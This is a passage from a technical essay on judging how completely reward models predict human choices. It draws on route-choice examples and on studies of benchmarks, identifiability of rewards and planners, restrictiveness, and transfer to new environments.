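| Wrong planner | Trips with a queue beyond the bridge, further ahead than the planner looks |
| Ignored habit | Trips by drivers who took the tunnel last time |
| Pooled people | Trips by the quarter of drivers who prefer the tunnel |

### Giving the benchmark more information step by step

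To narrow down the causes, researchers can train a series of benchmarks, each with more inputs than the last. The first uses only the features in the reward, for every place the planner can look ahead to. The errors below are hypothetical.

| Predictor | Log loss | Share of achievable gain | What the drop in error measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 1.10 | – | – |
| Reward model | 0.80 | 60% | What the model captures |
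| Benchmark with the reward's features | 0.75 | 10% | A wrong planner, or features combined in the wrong way |
| Benchmark with the full state | 0.68 | 14% | Features missing from the reward |
| Benchmark with state and history | 0.62 | 12% | Memory and habit |
| Benchmark with state, history and person | 0.60 | 4% | Lasting differences between people |

These richer benchmarks are for diagnosis. The reported score still needs a benchmark with the same inputs as the reward model.

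Each set of inputs needs a newly trained benchmark, because removing inputs from a trained network, as Oh and Gobet did, shows only what that network depended on. Xie warns that the effect of removing an input this way can't be added to the benefit of having it during training to get a total.

Even with retraining, the drop in error from adding an input doesn't show how much people rely on it. In Xie's simulation, past choices could partly substitute for past rewards, so a researcher who added past choices to the benchmark first could mistake learning for habit.

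The order of the steps also matters when two inputs overlap. Suppose the commuters differ in their preferences and none of them has a habit. A driver's last trip still gives a clue about their preferences, so adding it lowers the log loss from 0.562 to 0.503. Adding the driver's identity then lowers it to 0.397, so the last trip gets 36% of the credit. If identity is added first, it gets all of the credit.

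Researchers should therefore try both orders. If drivers repeat their last choice, adding the last trip will still lower the error after the benchmark includes the driver's identity. Researchers can also shuffle the past trips, because their order doesn't matter if drivers only have fixed preferences. Oh and Gobet used this kind of test on their language models. Shuffling earlier trials hardly changed the predictions for independent similarity judgments, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

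### Changing the planner and the reward separately

If the model loses accuracy even with the right features, researchers can keep the reward and try other planners, such as one that looks fewer steps ahead or misjudges travel times. They should refit β for each planner. Then they can return to the original planner and make the reward more flexible, for example by replacing a weighted sum with a neural network.

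A reward with too much freedom can hide a bad planner. Let p(a | s) be how often people take action a in state s, and suppose the reward can take any value for each state and action. Setting

r(s, a) = log p(a | s)

makes a soft-optimal planner with β = 1 reproduce people's behavior exactly. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 in every state, so V is zero everywhere and the planner has no reason to look ahead. The model is complete, but its reward is only a record of what people did. Researchers can prevent this by requiring the same feature weights to work across many maps or destinations.

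The credit given to each change again depends on the order. The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues included all four combinations of two planners and two rewards:

| Log loss per route | Linear reward | Neural network plus segment weights |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that considers all routes | 4.44 | 2.89 |
| Planner that considers the best route after each turn | 3.93 | 2.97 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right lowers the loss by 1.47 nats. If the planner changes first, that change lowers the loss by 0.51 and changing the reward lowers it by another 0.96. If the reward changes first, that change lowers the loss by 1.55, and changing the planner then raises it by 0.08. Averaging over the two orders gives each change a single share of the credit but doesn't show that the better planner depends on the reward, so researchers should report all four errors.

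### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of choosing one. Data alone can't identify both the planner and the reward. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior fits the data with any reward. A planner that minimizes reward also fits the data if it is paired with the negative of the true reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's rewards were known in some tasks or that the person planned almost optimally.

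Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving through small grid mazes. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks. The learned planner was a neural network designed to imitate step-by-step planning. To evaluate an inferred reward, they planned optimally with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. They also tested how well each planner and reward together predicted actions after the walls moved.

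| Planner | Reward earned, all simulated people | Reward earned, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the reward, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
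| Learned with the reward, from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning formula | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But for the optimal person, the exact formula recovered a much better reward than any network, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the networks' inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their results for all the simulated people are more mixed, because the exact formula earned only 8.7% when the person chose with Boltzmann noise.

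The method that best predicted the optimal person's actions recovered almost none of the reward. A learned planner can therefore raise completeness without showing whether the original reward or the original planner was wrong. The study also does not show how well these methods would work on real people.

### Comparing predictions with predictions

Once researchers know roughly what kind of information is missing, they need to find where the model fails. Looking for the actions it predicted worst is a poor method, as the four-in-a-row study found. If people take an action 5% of the time and both the model and the benchmark predict 5%, each has a log loss of 3.0 when people take that action, even though both probabilities are correct.

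Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, recommend comparing the model with the benchmark's predictions instead. Let f be the true average response in a situation, g the model's prediction, b the benchmark's prediction and σ² the variance of the noise in the data. On average,

(data − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

(b − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(b − f) + (b − f)²

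Researchers want to find situations where (f − g)² is large. In a large dataset, the biggest gaps between the model and single observations mostly reflect noise, because more observations produce more extreme chance deviations. The benchmark is a better guide than single observations when the last two terms of the second line add up to less than σ², which requires enough data to train the benchmark well.

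Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. They used 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their model is a reward model for a single choice. It adds up a value for each person or animal in a group, subtracts penalties if saving the group means swerving or if the group is crossing illegally, and uses the logistic rule to turn the totals into the probability of sparing each group. The benchmark was a neural network given the same information.

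The largest gap between the model and the data came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The model predicted 12% and the network predicted 17%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of people made that choice, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the result as noise. Random variation among 649 independent answers is very unlikely to produce such a result, so a data error seems more likely.

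The largest gaps between the model's and the network's predictions revealed a flaw in the model. When a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane, the model often predicted that people would save the animal, because the two penalties together outweighed the human's higher value. Most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule favoring humans over animals, refitted the model and looked for the next pattern.

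Their normalized AIC, a measure of fit, appears to be about twice the log loss per decision. On that assumption, uniform guessing would score 1.386, which gives these approximate completeness scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Normalized AIC | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of people and animals only | 71.9% | 1.161 | 58% |
| Penalties added | 75.6% | 1.052 | 86% |
| Six contrasts added, such as young against old | 76.0% | 1.021 | 94% |
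| Finer contrasts added | 76.4% | 1.019 | 95% |
| Two-way combinations added | 76.4% | 1.003 | 99% |
| Three-way combinations added | 76.8% | 0.999 | 100% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.999 | Benchmark |

The final model's 100% completeness partly reflects the stopping rule, since Agrawal and colleagues stopped when the model's results were as close as possible to the network's. A lookup table of answers to each dilemma reached 80.4% accuracy, but it was tested on the same decisions it was built from. Even if a model could reach 80.4% on new decisions, the final model would still be 88% complete, measured by accuracy.

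Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the patterns in new experiments with predictions registered in advance. In all 18 comparisons, people choosing between saving a human and saving a dog saved criminals less often than other humans. The experiments found three of the four effects predicted for the second pattern, that people excuse children for crossing illegally. They found all four effects predicted for the third, that people give lower-valued pedestrians less benefit of the doubt when there is no crossing signal. These tests matter because a pattern found by searching through a benchmark's predictions could be an accident of the data or the network.

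### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Another approach is to build a series of networks that make fewer and fewer assumptions about how people choose. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) does this with 9,831 choices between two gambles. Accuracy here is the share of gamble pairs for which the model favors the same gamble as most people.

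| Network | What it can learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How people value money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also how they distort probabilities | 82.33% |
| Value-based | Any way of valuing one gamble by itself | Not printed |
| Context-dependent | Any response to the pair of gambles | 84.81% |

Learning how people value money corresponds to learning the reward, and learning how they distort probabilities corresponds to learning part of the planner. Squared error fell most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other gamble. Most existing theories don't allow this dependence, and none of the 21 theories that Peterson and colleagues tested predicted better than prospect theory.

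The researchers found the problems where the context-dependent network had the greatest advantage and used them to build a simpler model. It mixes two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the gambles on offer. It also assigns a fixed probability to choosing a gamble whose outcomes are all worse than the other's. The new model reached 84.15% accuracy, closing about four-fifths of the gap between expected utility and the context-dependent network.

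Some of what the networks learned may be specific to the online participants. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that these participants chose clearly worse gambles more often than people in laboratory studies did. A network trained on laboratory data had a squared error of 0.0277 on the online test problems. The error fell to 0.0153 when they assumed that some online participants guessed and the others made noisier choices. The fixed probability for clearly worse gambles may therefore partly describe inattention. A researcher wouldn't want to explain such behavior with a new preference, even though a benchmark can predict it.

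The same approach could extend to strategic choices. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), a neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did.

### Automating the search

Language models can now propose the changes to a simple model that researchers used to find by inspection. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) used Centaur as the benchmark for a task in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. The program collected the choices that Centaur predicted better than a simple model did, then prompted the language model Qwen3-32B to rewrite the simple model's code. After five rounds, the revised models had an average AIC of 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur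 (lower is better), and the best one reached 71.7. If each AIC covers one person's 96 choices, guessing would score 133, and the average revised model would be about 86% complete. The program fitted the parameters to the same choices, so this isn't a held-out score.

The program also selected choices after seeing what people did. Suppose people choose at random, the simple model predicts 50% and the benchmark wrongly predicts 60%. The benchmark will look better on half of the choices, and the program will give all of them to the language model to explain as failures of the simple model. Kuperwajs and colleagues, studying four-in-a-row, instead selected situations by the difference between the two sets of predictions, which avoids favoring choices that matched the benchmark's prediction by chance.

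Automated search can produce models that use data from later trials to predict the current choice. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model generate and improve programs that predict choices. Their system changes the data from later trials and rejects any program whose current prediction changes. It also removes redundant parameters. On a two-step planning task, the resulting models had an average BIC (a measure of fit that penalizes parameters; lower is better) of about 221 on held-out people, compared with 255 for the better of two simplified standard models. Without a benchmark for how well choices can be predicted, these figures don't show how much predictable behavior the models still miss.

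A search can also find several different programs that predict behavior equally well, which *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) identifies as a central challenge. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to narrow the choice by giving both behavioral data and information about a language model's internal activity to the program that proposes models.

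### Habits and mistakes

One objection to closing every gap is that some predictable behavior has nothing to do with what people want. In an essay on errors in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords. A model that doesn't account for forgetting might infer that the person likes resetting passwords. Adding that preference to the reward could improve completeness but make the reward less accurate.

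They also simulated inferences about Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that assumed optimal planning with random noise assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed her to give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness never did. Her delay is predictable behavior that should be modeled in the planner rather than in the reward function.

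A pattern adds the same amount to the completeness score whether researchers model it in the reward or in the planner, so they don't need to put habits in the reward to get a high score. They can add a term to the planner that makes repeating the last action more likely, then report the score with and without it. Changing the consequences of an action can help them decide where a pattern belongs. If roadworks make a driver's usual route ten minutes slower and the driver knowingly keeps taking it for a week, habit becomes a more plausible explanation than a preference for speed.

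Even when a model predicts behavior well, people can dispute whether that behavior reflects someone's values. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex reveals anything about the pilot's values. The answer depends on the mental processes behind the action, which behavioral data don't record. Similarly, people gave criminals less protection in the Moral Machine, but we can't tell from their choices whether this reflects a considered principle or a prejudice they would reject on reflection.

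## Checking what a high score says about the reward

A reward model can be fully complete even if its reward is the opposite of what people want. Suppose drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and 73% take the bridge. A Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1 predicts this if the reward is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel:

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.73

With β = −1, the planner makes the same prediction if the reward is −1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel, because (−1) × (−1) is also 1. Under the positive reward, drivers like the bridge and usually choose what they like, whereas under the negative reward they dislike the bridge and usually choose what they dislike. The two models have the same error on any dataset, so they have the same completeness.

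The same is true of whole trajectories, since the Boltzmann formula depends only on the product βR(τ). Requiring β to be positive rules out the perverse drivers but not every explanation of this kind. Drivers who dislike the bridge, plan with β = 1 and mistake its entrance for the tunnel's would also take the bridge 73% of the time. Which explanation is correct doesn't matter for forecasting traffic, but it does for a navigation app that is supposed to send drivers where they want to go.

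### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves a general version of this result. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The proof assumes the observer already knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

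For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. One example is the planner mentioned earlier that ignores the reward. When the policy is a person's behavior, every such pair of planner and reward reproduces it exactly and would be 100% complete. Researchers therefore can't learn anything about the reward from even a perfect score unless they restrict the planner.

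This problem is more serious than the usual one, in which several rewards share an optimal policy. An observer who sees optimal behavior in enough environments can tell those rewards apart, except for harmless differences such as scale. But if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, more environments may not help. A machine that guesses the reward wrong can also perform badly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which that policy falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

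An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They consider three degenerate pairs, which reproduce behavior without explaining it:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for the others |
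| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for the others |

For any compatible pair, including the true one, running the planner on the reward gives π, and a short additional program turns π into any of the pairs in the table. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing a reward is even easier. The program only has to negate the reward and have the planner negate it again, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

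Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a realistic pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, it has to account for why an irrelevant number affects people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem doesn't depend on it. If the realistic pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity still wouldn't favor it over them. The proof for the degenerate pairs assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

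### Assumptions and data that narrow the choice

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which they can't derive from behavior. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests they share such assumptions.

Most reward models already include one. By choosing a Boltzmann-rational planner with a positive β, researchers assume that people choose better options more often. For a single choice, this determines the reward up to its scale and an added constant, because the log odds of two options equal β times the difference in their rewards. Sequences leave more freedom. Rearranging the step-by-step formulas for Q, V and π gives

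β r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − expected V(s′)

For any V that is zero at the end of the trip, this formula gives a reward that reproduces π exactly. Setting V to zero everywhere gives log π, the reward that merely records what people did. Different choices of V can lead to different predictions if the road network changes, so data from a changed network can help researchers choose between them. Such data cannot distinguish a reward with a positive β from the negated reward with −β, because the two lead to the same predictions on every network.

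Other methods relax the assumption about the planner and rely on something else instead. Mindermann and Armstrong describe work by Evans and colleagues, who allowed for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Shah and colleagues used tasks in which the reward was known. Researchers could also ask drivers whether they like the bridge, but would have to assume that the answers are accurate. The reliability of the inferred reward depends on how accurate these assumptions are.

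### Restrictiveness

Fixing the planner doesn't help much if the reward is flexible enough to fit almost any behavior. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this flexibility by fitting a model to synthetic behavior. They define a set of eligible prediction rules, meaning patterns of behavior that satisfy some basic constraints, and draw rules f from it uniformly at random. Then

restrictiveness = average of min d(model, f) / average of d(baseline, f)

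Here d measures how far predictions are from the synthetic behavior, and the minimum is over the model's parameters. For probabilities, d can be the KL divergence from f to the model. Researchers estimate restrictiveness by drawing many rules, fitting the model to each, and dividing the model's average distance by the baseline's. They need no human data apart from the list of situations. A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

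Under log loss or squared error, one minus restrictiveness is the same calculation as completeness, except that it uses synthetic people and pools over all the draws. It therefore shows how complete the model would look if people behaved arbitrarily within the constraints.

Restrictiveness uses approximate fit because exact fit can be misleading. Selten's older measure is the share of possible datasets that a model fits exactly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang compare two models of a pair of outcomes between 0 and 1. One requires the second outcome to be larger than the first. The other divides the square of possible outcomes into a grid and allows every other cell. Each fits half of the possibilities exactly, but the first has a restrictiveness of 0.30 and the second only 0.02, because every point in the square is close to a cell that the second model allows.

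Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied the measure to lotteries, first moves in games, and the spread of a microfinance program through 43 Indian villages:

| Data | Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries over gains | Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Lotteries over gains | Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Games | Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 44% |
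| Games | Level 1 with logistic errors | 1 | 0.970 | 73% |
| Games | Cognitive hierarchy with logistic errors | 2 | 0.971 | 73% |
| Villages | Regression on village leaders' centrality | 1 | 0.976 | 26% |
| Villages | Regression on eight network measures | 8 | 0.810 | 36% |
| Villages | Model of how news spreads | 4 | 0.933 | 7% |

For the lotteries, synthetic answers had to lie between the two prizes and be higher for a lottery that was better in every respect. Prospect theory would be 72% complete on these synthetic answers, which makes its 95% on real answers less impressive. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, would be 53% complete on the synthetic answers but is only 27% complete on the real ones, so its restrictions don't match how people behave.

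The game models can fit very little of the synthetic behavior, so a completeness of 73% is good evidence that they capture something specific to people. Counting parameters would not have revealed this difference. Restrictiveness also depends on the situations. The restrictiveness of prospect theory rises to 0.57 for a set of lotteries with three outcomes and 0.83 for one with six. The 92% reported earlier is for two-prize lotteries, where the theory is most flexible.

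Comparing versions of a model can show whether a parameter is worth adding. In prospect theory, the parameter for the curvature of probability weighting greatly improves completeness and only slightly reduces restrictiveness. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole weighting curve improves completeness only slightly and greatly reduces restrictiveness.

### Fitting a reward model to synthetic policies

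Researchers can calculate the restrictiveness of a reward model in five steps:

1. Choose the states, how much each one counts, and the baseline.
2. Define the eligible policies. For example, drivers might have to choose a turn that is worse in every respect less than half the time.
3. Draw action probabilities at random for every state, and discard policies that break the constraints.
4. Fit the reward and the planner's parameters to each synthetic policy. The probabilities are known, so there is no need to simulate individual choices.
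5. Divide the model's average distance from the policies by the baseline's.

Suppose a right turn is two minutes faster than a left turn at junction A and two minutes slower at junction B. Drivers take the faster turn 80% of the time at A and 65% at B, so they slightly prefer turning right. One reward model uses only travel time and a fitted β. Another has a separate constant for each turn at each junction. The synthetic policies can assign any probabilities to the turns at the two junctions. The baseline assigns 50% to each turn, and the error measure is the Brier score.

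| Reward | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, β zero or positive | 90% | 0.75 |
| Travel time, β of either sign | 90% | 0.50 |
| Constant for each turn | 100% | 0 |

The travel-time model has to give the faster turn the same probability at both junctions, and the best compromise is 72.5%, with β = 0.48 per minute. Allowing a negative β lets the model fit imaginary drivers who prefer slower turns, which lowers its restrictiveness without improving its predictions of real drivers. The model with constants fits any behavior at these junctions, so its 100% score is not evidence that drivers pursue a reward.

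Restrictiveness can't identify the sign of the reward either. A model that rewards drivers for every extra minute and requires β to be zero or negative allows exactly the same policies as the model in the first row.

On a large map, drawing each junction's probabilities separately produces behavior too erratic for any model with a dozen weights to fit, so nearly every small model would have a restrictiveness close to 1. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) draw synthetic rules from Gaussian processes, random functions that can give similar outputs for similar inputs. Researchers could use these to generate drivers who behave alike at similar junctions.

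Fudenberg, Gao and You also extend the measure from models to fitting procedures. They give a procedure a limited number of noise-free examples from each synthetic rule and score the predictions it returns. This version suits neural rewards because the training algorithm may never find the network's best weights. On the lottery data, a language model that made predictions directly and an AI agent that wrote and ran code were almost equally complete, but the agent was substantially less restrictive. A two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as they were and more restrictive than either.

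### Scoring parameters fixed in advance

Restrictiveness still leaves researchers free to fit a model's parameters to the behavior they test it on. The measure that Einsiedler used to score theories without fitting them is called probabilistic completeness. It draws the parameters from a prior distribution chosen beforehand:

probabilistic completeness = (naive error − average error of the draws) / (naive error − irreducible error)

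The result can't exceed the completeness of the best-fitting parameters, because an average error can't be lower than the smallest one.

Einsiedler scored three theories on the Zurich lotteries over gains, using the midpoint between each lottery's two prizes as the naive baseline. The literature prior for prospect theory came from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates in 166 papers, and its width reflected how much the estimates varied between studies. A uniform prior gave equal weight to every parameter value in the range the literature allows.

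| Theory | Fitted | Literature prior | Share of fitted score kept | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% | 66% | −50% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | 85% | −21% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% | 3% | −83% |

Expected utility kept the largest share of its fitted score, but prospect theory still predicted best under the literature priors. Disappointment aversion's 2% has a standard error of 14 points, so the model may be no better than the baseline. It had looked slightly better than expected utility when fitted.

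Probabilistic completeness penalizes disagreement between draws from the prior, as well as error in their average prediction. Suppose 60% of drivers turn right, and the prior gives equal weight to a reward that predicts 90% and one that predicts 30%. The average prediction is exactly right. But under the Brier score, each draw's squared distance from the truth is 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a 50% guess. Probabilistic completeness is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.01, or −800%. Similarly, the average prediction from prospect theory's uniform prior was 81% complete, although its typical draw predicted worse than the midpoint.

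That penalty is appropriate if the prior represents uncertainty about one set of parameters for everybody, but not if it describes how people differ. For the second case, Einsiedler compares the predicted spread of answers with the real one. By this measure, the single best-fitting version of prospect theory was 29% complete, while a fitted mix of parameter values was 89% complete. A prior based on the types of people found in two other samples, from Zurich and Beijing, reached 70% without fitting to the test data.

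To score a reward model this way, researchers would need a prior over rewards, drawn from earlier studies that use comparable features and put their weights on a common scale. Fitted weights usually include β, so a weight of 2 in one study may mean the same as a weight of 1 in another. Ratios of weights are easier to compare, such as how many extra minutes a driver would accept to avoid a left turn. The prior also has to cover the reward, β and the other planner parameters jointly, because drawing them separately could produce combinations that no study found.

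The prior should exclude the data used for testing. Einsiedler's meta-analysis included the Zurich study, but that study was only one of 166 papers and had little influence. Neural rewards pose another problem because a single weight's meaning doesn't carry over from one network to another. Researchers could instead treat complete reward functions trained in other cities as draws from the prior.

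### Transfer to new environments

Using a prior tests whether parameters from earlier studies predict new data, and a transfer test checks whether a model fitted in one environment predicts well in another. Andrews and colleagues measure how well models transfer in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. According to Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, highly flexible black-box models transferred worse in that study than less flexible economic models when predicting how people value lotteries. A likely reason is that flexible models learn details specific to one dataset.

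Researchers can test a reward model in a new environment by keeping the fitted reward and β, computing behavior there with the planner, and calculating completeness. They should train the benchmark on data from the new environment, because completeness depends on the irreducible error there.

The two junctions show why a less complete model may transfer better. Suppose roadworks add six minutes to the right turn at junction A, making it four minutes slower than the left turn, and the share of drivers who turn right falls from 80% to 17%. The travel-time model predicts 13% and is 98% complete at this junction. The model with constants still predicts 80%, so its completeness is −264%. It was the more complete model before the roadworks because it captured drivers' preference for right turns, but its constants also included the effect of travel time, which the planner could not separate out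 and update.

More flexibility would have helped if it had come from one constant shared by all right turns. A reward with that constant and travel time fits the original behavior at both junctions and predicts about 17% after the roadworks. Separate constants have the same weakness as the segment weights in the Google Maps study, which couldn't help on roads missing from the training data.

In Einsiedler's results, the model that was more complete on gains predicted worse on losses. Draws from prospect theory's prior for gains were 64% complete on gains but −26% complete when applied unchanged to lotteries over losses. Predicting the expected value was 49% complete on gains and about 39% on losses. Einsiedler attributes prospect theory's failure mainly to the two largest loss lotteries, where people were more risk-averse than its value function can express.

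A model can have the right form and still transfer poorly when its parameters are fixed. When Einsiedler fitted prospect theory to the losses, it was 98% complete. Liang notes that researchers may want a model for settings where the parameters differ, for example if all populations are risk-averse but to different degrees. Researchers testing how well a reward model transfers could therefore report one score with every parameter fixed and another after refitting only β.

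### The dispute over in-domain prediction

Researchers have good reason to judge a reward by how well it predicts behavior in the environment where they fitted it. If they want to forecast traffic in the same city, those are the predictions they need. They can also run the test with data they already have. A reward may pass a transfer test in one new environment and fail in another, so the result depends on which environment they choose. Being restrictive also doesn't make up for poor predictions. The model of how news spreads through villages is detailed and restrictive, but it captures only 7% of the predictable variation.

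However, people often want to use a reward for something other than predicting familiar behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong list three reasons to learn a reward instead of imitating a policy. A machine may have to outperform people, work in new environments or be interpretable. In the first two cases, it will face choices for which there is no recorded behavior, and the reward has to be right for those choices too.

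Fudenberg, Gao and You provide evidence that fitting behavior better doesn't guarantee better predictions of how it will change. They simulated markets with known price elasticities, which describe how sales respond to prices, and fitted several logit models. The simplest has the same form as a one-step Boltzmann-rational planner. The more elaborate models fitted market shares better but did not estimate elasticities more accurately. However, an AI agent and a pretrained network for tabular data were more accurate than the logit models on both shares and elasticities, so fit and predictions of change can also improve together.

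Fudenberg, Gao and You could compare predicted market shares using real cereal sales, but not elasticities, which can't be observed directly in those data. Researchers who study drivers sometimes have better evidence, because roads close and tolls change. They can fit a reward to trips made before such a change, then measure its completeness on held-out trips from the same period and score it on trips made after the change.
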